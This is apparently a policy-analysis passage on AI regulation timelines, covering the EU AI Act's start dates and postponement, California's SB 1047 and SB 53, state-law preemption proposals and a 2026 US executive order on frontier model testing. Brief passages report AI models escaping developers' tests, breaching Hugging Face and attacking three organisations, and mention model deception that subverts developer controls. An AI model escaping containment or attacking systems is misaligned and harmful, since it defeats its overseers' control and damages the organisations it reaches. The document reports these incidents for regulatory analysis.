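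The Blackwell ban would take effect quickly but might not last long, which is unusual for a statute. If it took effect at the end of December 2026 and Congress did not extend it, it would expire in mid-2028, about six months before the next inauguration, so it would not bind a president who took office in 2029. It would still stop the current president from trading Blackwell chips away in 2027, when the critical period would begin under the shortest timelines.

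## The EU AI Act, a slow law with staggered start dates

The European Union's AI Act is slower and more durable than a US ban on Blackwell sales, which could take effect within weeks and expire in 2028. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and many of its duties still hadn't started in December 2026. Opponents would find it hard to remove because only the Commission can propose a repeal.

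### Five dates for one law

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. Its parts start to apply on different dates. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists those dates as amended in 2026 by the Digital Omnibus.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start | Time from proposal to current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
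| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

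The fastest part of the AI Act took 50% longer than the two-and-a-half-year lag that the worked example assumed for its federal statute.

For frontier AI, the duties on general-purpose models matter most. These are models that can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every developer of such a model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks of serious harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. The duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

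The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026. A cautious planner would measure the law's lag up to that date. Some companies will have complied earlier because they knew fines were coming.

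### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. A model with no particular use didn't fit the scheme, and the proposal set no specific duties for such models.

National governments began discussing the gap later that year. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed a position that would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, voting to impose duties directly on the companies that develop the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn because they preferred codes of conduct, but in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models.

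The duties on general-purpose models started about two years and two months after Parliament's vote, half the time shown in the table. They could start that soon because a bill was already going through the EU institutions. If the EU had finished the Act in two years, by April 2023, it would probably have had weak rules for frontier models or none, and the Commission would have had to propose an amendment. The slow process helped only because ChatGPT happened to be released while the text could still be changed.

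A law is much harder to adapt after adoption. The Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold on its own, unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. But the Commission can't change which activities the Act covers, and by 2026 this limit had become the bigger problem, because AI agents were breaking out of developers' own tests.

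*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024 about how to keep such rules relevant. They broadly agreed that implementation and enforcement would matter more than the law's scope or technical details. Very few of them worked in industry, and they answered before any of the Act's duties had started. The 2026 incidents suggest that they underrated scope.

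### The postponement of the high-risk duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Under the proposal, the rules would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance on compliance were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the national governments dropped the link to standards and guidance and fixed the start at those latest dates.

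The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. It took 250 days to go from proposal to law, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

The case for delay is that the EU hadn't finished its own preparations. Standards specify which tests and records will satisfy the law. Without them, a company has to guess, and may have to pay for the same work twice when the standards arrive. According to the regulation's preamble, late standards and late national authorities made the burden heavier than lawmakers expected, and keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be, though the deadline for all 27 was August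 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons likewise describes the delay as time to write standards, tools and guidelines.

Critics see the Digital Omnibus as a retreat. Ojanen and colleagues call it deregulatory and link it to geopolitical competition, while CMS calls it "practical optimisation". One reply to the argument about standards is that the EU could have taken the gentler step of letting the duties start on time and holding back the fines for a year, as it had already done for general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of those models, recalls supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative.

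The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties start, including new copies sold later, unless the developer significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old calendar, but under the new one it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI products change often, which will limit the damage. The missing standards justified giving companies more time, but they were a poor reason to exempt what companies sell in the meantime.

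The EU has delayed the Act's duties on high-risk AI but has not repealed any of them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans. A researcher who checked whether the Act was still on the books, as Freitas-Groff did for referendum results, would count it as a success. In the formula, the survival of the high-risk duties is close to 1, but the chance that they are binding is 0 for any critical period that ends before December 2027.

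Postponement is also easier to win than repeal. Its supporters don't have to argue that a rule is wrong, only that companies and regulators aren't ready for it. The Commission's exclusive right to propose changes didn't protect the start date, because the Commission itself wanted the delay. If the standards are late again in 2027, supporters of another delay can make the same argument. An advocate who has won a statute therefore has to keep defending its start date, and should make sure that somebody finishes the standards.

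The EU can act quickly when there is wide agreement. The amendment's two new bans, on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, only about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

### Starting earlier or rolling out faster

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) uses the Act's calendar to compare two ways of reducing regulatory lag: starting sooner, and shortening the rollout once a law has passed. Its simulation has two S-shaped curves, one for the spread of generative AI and one for the extent to which regulation covers it. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while AI is ahead.

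In the baseline, coverage reaches 10% when the Act enters into force, 1.67 years after ChatGPT's launch, and 90% two years later. Starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while halving the rollout to one year cuts it by 30.3%.

The two-to-one ratio comes almost entirely from Kim's assumption that the midpoint of the coverage curve falls at the start date plus half the rollout time. Taking a year off the start therefore moves the midpoint a year earlier, while taking a year off the rollout moves it six months earlier. Kim says the figures illustrate this mechanism and are not precise predictions.

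The simulation also predates the postponement. Extending the rollout to three years and four months, until December 2027, makes the burden about 45% larger than in the baseline.

The simulation is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Its AI curve reaches 90% by mid-2025 and then flattens, so most of the burden falls in years already past, whereas the people most worried about catastrophe expect the worst dangers later. It weights each month of missing regulation only by the size of the gap and includes no critical period when a gap would matter more. It also takes AI's growth rate from computing power, assumes that all of this growth turns into social impact, and uses no data on actual harm.

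The model leaves out the possibility that an earlier start could also have made the law worse. Starting a year earlier would have meant August 2023, four months before negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models. Kim suggests beginning with guidelines or other soft law instead of waiting for a flawless statute, which amounts to a quick win followed by a durable one. The simulation doesn't test whether the quick win would make the durable one more likely.

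### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began by sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that they went to more than 30 developers. The Commission left out some companies because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

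By then it had a serious case to look into. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Developers had been required to report serious incidents for nearly a year, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for not doing so.

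Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

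The Commission can fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers to these requests. It can also demand access to a model and test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, or take a model off the EU market. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

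By early December the Commission had used none of these stronger powers against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

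Any investigation would face a legal problem, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers doubt that it covers incidents in a developer's own tests. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that such incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. How the Commission and the courts settle this may matter more than the size of any fine, because forecasters with the shortest timelines expect the decisive step, AI that automates AI research, to happen inside the companies. If the lawyers are right, a developer could use such a model for research for months before the Act applied to it.

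The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Uuk notes that Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to fund ways of checking what developers report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

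### Critical periods in 2027, 2030 and 2035

If the critical period comes in 2027, the duties on general-purpose models will be in force and backed by fines, but with only months to spare. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the dangerous ones will be newer. The Commission will have little experience of enforcement, and its extra capacity for evaluating models may only just exist. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives 2027 as the target for getting that capacity running.

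The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending would start in December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products would start after 2027. This delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it may seem, because a biased hiring tool is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But AI that helps run electricity, water and digital networks also counts as high-risk. An attack or failure there could be very serious, and the delay would leave those systems without the Act's safeguards for another 16 months.

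By 2030 every part of the Act will apply, although some older systems used by public authorities will have until August of that year to comply. The AI Office will have had more than three years to hire people, develop its testing and learn from its first cases. The Act would therefore work much better in a critical period in 2030 than in one in 2027, even though frontier developers would have the same legal duties in both years.

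The Act will still be law in 2035 unless the EU repeals it. European elections are due in 2029 and 2034, and if the Act had a 95% chance of surviving each, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting until then. It is less certain that the Act would still cover the AI that matters. The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold as training methods change, but extending the Act to models that developers keep for their own use would probably take an amendment. Judging by the record so far, an amendment could take from eight months to more than three years.

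## State AI safety laws and the proposals to suspend them for a fixed number of years

US states can pass AI laws much faster than the EU. California's legislature took less than seven months to pass SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. Even with the veto, California went from proposal to binding duties in under two years, less than half the time the EU took for its rules on general-purpose models.

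Congress can preempt state laws, and since 2025 some of its members have proposed suspending state AI laws, first for ten years, then five, then three. The usual question about timing is whether a policy will last until the critical period, but opponents of a suspension want it to expire before that period begins.

### What California lost by waiting a year

Both bills applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but they imposed very different requirements on developers.

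| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | A written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down | Nothing |
| Before release | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report on the model and its risks |
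| Outside checks | A yearly audit from 2026 | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The most important provision lost between SB 1047 and SB 53 was the restriction on release. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general go to court over a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. Under SB 53, a company can release any model as long as it publishes the required documents and they are honest. The penalties also shrank. SB 1047's maximum for a first serious violation would have been $20 million for a model that used $200 million of computing power.

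SB 53 makes companies' voluntary safety commitments partly enforceable. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which the government-relations firm MultiState (2025) summarises as incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and give a reason.

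The law also covers some risks that arise before a model is released. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. How far the EU's AI Act applies to internal use is disputed.

The year's delay did little harm, because SB 1047's first duties would have started in January 2025 and the critical period did not fall in that year. But the eventual law was weaker, as was typical of the second attempts that Freitas-Groff studied in Congress, and this reduces its effect in every later year. However, a stronger law might have provoked federal preemption sooner. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought such rules should be federal.

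### What SB 53 has produced so far

The visible result is published frameworks of uneven quality. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the Institute for Law & AI's assessment of federal legislation, reports that the framework from Elon Musk's xAI describes the company's practices only in cursory, general terms. The framework still complies, because California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

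The incident reports may be more useful, but outsiders can't see them. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The definition of an incident is also narrow. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says that the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls and increases catastrophic risk. Nobody reported any injuries when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-known AI accident of the year. Unless the models' behaviour met the test for deception, the law may not have required a report.

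SB 53's largest effect so far may be on other laws. Bullock finds that New York and Illinois adopted transparency rules substantially identical to California's, and that the first serious federal bill copied some of the California law's provisions almost word for word. A state law can therefore have a lasting effect even if Congress later preempts it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act moved from stricter to lighter requirements, as California's two bills had, but within a single bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The final version drops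 that ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did adoption take? | Under eight months, ending in a veto | Under nine months | About nine months to signature, and longer for the rewrite |
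| When do its duties bind? | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What ended or weakened it? | The governor's veto | Nothing so far | The governor's amendments |
| What has it left? | A starting point for later bills | Public frameworks and a model for other laws | Nothing yet |

Illinois passed its own frontier safety law in 2026, which requires audits by outside firms, one of the protections that California had dropped. Bullock doubts the audits will work well. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, so the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write standards for them. After Newsom vetoed California's audit requirement, it took almost two years for a state to pass one, and Illinois's version is weaker.

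### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought it was premature rather than wrong in principle. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, gives the fullest version of this argument in *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay on his blog, Hyperdimensional.

Ball distinguishes today's language models, however good they become, from future systems that could pursue goals over long periods and keep learning from experience. He thinks existing law can mostly handle the first group, but the second might require governments to rethink almost everything. He guesses that developers will first build such systems between 2029 and 2035. He has little confidence in those dates, and would not be very surprised if the systems came much sooner, or at all surprised if they came much later.

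He will act on an uncertain forecast in his personal decisions, but he wants more confidence before recommending a law that imposes costs on millions of people. Although he suspected in 2024 that AI models would soon increase the risk of biological and cyber attacks, he opposed SB 1047 because he was not sure enough when the threat would arrive or what form it would take.

Early choices in regulation also constrain later ones. A law fixes its writers' assumptions, which may prove wrong in ways nobody could have foreseen. Ball's example is SB 1047's threshold for training computation, which he says was out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. Newer "reasoning" models gain much of their ability from computation they do while answering a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ball thinks lawmakers should be more cautious about regulating AI than other subjects because it changes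 so fast. He favours "no regrets" policies, which would be useful whether or not far more powerful systems arrive.

Ball also publicly committed to reconsidering his view if models got better at reflecting on a problem, noticing mistakes and starting again, which they did poorly in early 2024. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model. After testing it for a few weeks, Ball concluded that o1 was the breakthrough he had described. He became more confident that the catastrophic risks were real, and a year later he supported SB 53.

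A test like this handles an uncertain timeline well because it ties support for a law to evidence that anyone can check. But the evidence has to arrive early enough for a legislature to act on it. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, two weeks after California's legislature passed SB 1047 and 17 days before the veto. The legislature's session was over, so the next bill could not become law until the following autumn.

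Almost 16 months passed between the release of o1 and the date SB 53 took effect. With the same delay, a warning sign in December 2026 would lead to a binding state law in about April 2028. That is early enough if Ball's range of 2029 to 2035 is right, but too late if the critical period comes in 2027.

The computation threshold is also a weaker example of path dependence than Ball suggests. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027. SB 53, which Ball supported, is more rigid on this point because it sets the threshold in the statute and officials can only recommend that the legislature change it. But SB 53's duties are much easier to meet, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage.

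A reader of the essay replied that waiting can be path dependent too, because governments that do nothing during a critical window may be unable to act later. Ball himself predicts that AI politics will become coarser, more populist and more entangled with corporate interests. Lawmakers who wait may therefore learn which policies are wise just as those policies become harder to pass. In the formula, waiting can improve a policy's effect, *e*, while lowering its chance of adoption, *a*.

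California's experience partly supports both of them. The state did get a second chance, and Ball's support shows how better evidence can widen a bill's coalition. But SB 53 did not bring back the audits or the restriction on release, and California nearly lost its second chance. Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the US Senate was debating a bill that could have stopped the state from enforcing it.

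### The ten-year moratorium and the Senate vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the United States in its competition with China. The Senate's version made some federal broadband money for states depend on compliance. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force, but the bill would not have replaced the state AI laws it suspended.

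Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that June that the ban was too long. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that nobody could foresee what the world would be like in ten. He argued that a ban that long, with no federal plan, would stop states from acting and leave no national policy as a backstop. He called for a federal transparency standard instead.

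At the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, such as those on child safety. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote showed that a ban offering nothing in return had almost no support once senators had to vote on it separately. It didn't measure their views on AI timelines, because many cared more about protecting children, musicians or states' rights than about catastrophic risk.

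Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again in November to pass the moratorium and considered adding it to the annual defence bill. Rep. Matsui (2025) and other lawmakers wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose this and a planned executive order on the same subject. Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill, and Trump turned to the executive order.

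### Trump's December 2025 order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The Commerce Department also had to list such laws by March 2026.

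A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out that the order displaced no existing requirements, so state laws stay in effect unless someone challenges them successfully. The order bound federal agencies immediately, but it could affect the states only through lawsuits, money and pressure.

The order's clearest test was in Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. This was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit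 Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court never ruled, because Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

If the next president revokes the order, Colorado's original law won't come back. The order may therefore have had a lasting effect without preempting any state law. How much the order contributed is uncertain, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 under pressure from industry.

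The order deterred other states less. Six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois passed its law the following spring.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

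### Three years of preemption in exchange for federal duties

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft offered states' rights advocates a different bargain. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, and put federal duties in their place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the sponsors wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

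The draft took most of its duties on developers from SB 53, including public frameworks and incident reports. Penalties would have been as high as $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft added regular audits by private firms that CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license and supervise. It would also have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* stresses that the draft gave no agency the power to block a model before release.

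Bullock considers this a real improvement on the state laws, because the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the frameworks, which would address ones as thin as xAI's, and licensing the auditors would discourage them from competing to be lenient. He also wants the federal government to start building expertise before it needs it, since that takes years. But the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

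He still judged the draft harmful overall because of its preemption clause. Trahan's office described the clause mainly as a transfer of the frontier safety laws to the federal level, but acknowledged that it would also displace California's law on disclosing training data. Bullock expects courts to apply the clause more broadly, judging a state law by what it does rather than how it is worded. He cites a Supreme Court decision striking down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. On the same reasoning, a child-safety rule for chatbots could be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

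Bullock worries most that the draft would also have blocked laws that states haven't written yet. As AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly complained that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

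### Comparing the length of a ban with the forecasts

The harm from a ban on state laws depends on the chance that the critical period begins before the ban ends. The table assumes that a ban starts in January 2027 and compares two timelines. The short one uses Brendan Halstead's August 2026 forecast of a 60% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The long one uses the expert panel's roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The table treats each event as the start of the critical period and spreads the probability evenly between the dates given.

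| Length of ban | Ends in January | Chance that the critical period starts during it, short forecast | The same, long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2030 | 60% | 5% |
| 5 years | 2032 | 68% | 8% |
| 10 years | 2037 | At least 80% | 17% |

Under the short forecast, most of the harm from a ban comes in its first three years. Cutting the ban from ten years to three would still leave it in force on 60% of the possible dates for transformative AI. Someone who shares Amodei's view that AI could transform the world within two years should object to all three lengths, and would find a shorter ban a poor concession. Under the long forecast, even a ten-year ban is more likely than not to end before transformative AI arrives.

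The length of the ban matters most to people whose timelines are neither very short nor very long. If Ball's guess of 2029 to 2035 means an equal chance in each of those seven years, a three-year ban covers 14% of the probability, a five-year ban 43% and a ten-year ban all of it.

The start date also matters. The five-year ban proposed as a compromise in June 2025 would have ended in mid-2030. The three-year ban in the 2026 draft would end only six months earlier if it started in January 2027, so it was not much of an improvement for states that wanted to be free to act by 2030.

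The calculation also has to include the federal duties gained in exchange for the ban. Suppose that in a critical period state laws would do 1 unit of good and the federal duties would do *y* units. With the bargain, only the federal duties apply during the ban, and both apply afterwards. Without it, only the state laws apply. If the ban covers a share *p* of the possible dates of the critical period, the bargain on average gains *y* units and loses *p*, so it is worthwhile if *y* is greater than *p*.

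With a three-year ban, the federal duties would therefore need to do more than 60% as much good as the state laws on the short forecast, but only 5% as much on the long one. If half the benefit of the federal duties only repeated what state laws did, these figures would rise to 75% and about 10%. The 2025 moratorium fails the test on any timeline because its *y* was zero. Bullock's objection is, in effect, that the states' unit should include everything they might pass by 2029, which would make the federal duties smaller in comparison.

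This reasoning assumes that the ban ends on schedule. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date still helps states, because they regain their power if Congress does not act. Existing laws such as SB 53 would generally become enforceable again on the day the ban ended. If new laws needed a year to pass and take effect, as SB 53 did, a three-year ban would keep new state rules from applying for four years.

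### Federal preemption in December 2026

The sponsors soon narrowed their proposal. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as part of the same framework. The bill's ban on new state duties for AI developers would cover only three areas of frontier safety: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. State laws on the use of AI and the protection of minors would remain in force.

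The summary gives no end date for this restriction. States would lose less than under the June draft, but they might lose it permanently, so the federal duties would have to be at least as good as the state rules they replaced. They might well be, since the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, which is more than SB 1047 offered. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in reactions gathered by Capitol Releases.

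In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The length of the preemption would then hardly matter, because states could always add protections. The remaining difficulty is who decides whether a law is more protective. A company could argue that a state's rule was different but not more protective, and a court might take years to decide.

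None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless this Congress passes it before 3 January 2027. No court has ruled on the administration's case against state AI laws, and the FTC's statement is still a proposal.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Democratic control makes a ban on state AI laws with nothing in return unlikely before 2029. It doesn't guarantee a federal safety law, because the filibuster remains and Trump can veto a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed to regulation.

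In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were also split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping rules of their own. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has since published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. If it moved as slowly as the small AI measures that Hung and colleagues timed, even a bill introduced in January would not pass until 2028. Until then, frontier developers in the United States will mainly have to follow the laws of California and, from 1 January, New York.

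## Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI testing and the attempts to put it into law

Federal officials also review frontier models before release, but under an executive order that lets developers refuse. Donald Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, a little over sixteen months after he revoked Biden's order.

The order took about five weeks to prepare. In April Anthropic had announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. By the end of the month White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that Trump shelved a draft in May and signed a revised version after officials cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Some officials had likened the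 plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs before sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the draft and the final order ruled that out.

### What the order asks of developers

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a testing system. They had to write a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) could designate a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies, give officials access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

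Officials can have a covered model for up to 30 days before those partners receive it, but a company that hands over its model only two days ahead is still within the order's terms. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control, would not qualify on those grounds, although Biden's order had listed both dangers.

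The order provided no new funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the order's new clearinghouse, which coordinates efforts to find and fix software flaws. The paper also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

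Before the order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models to CAISI, the testing centre that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expanded those agreements, mainly by adding classified NSA tests and a regular slot for review before release.

### A framework that the public has not seen

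The administration finished the framework almost exactly on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting about it the next day and agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but smaller developers did not attend.

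Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several agencies review the model together. During the review, it stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.

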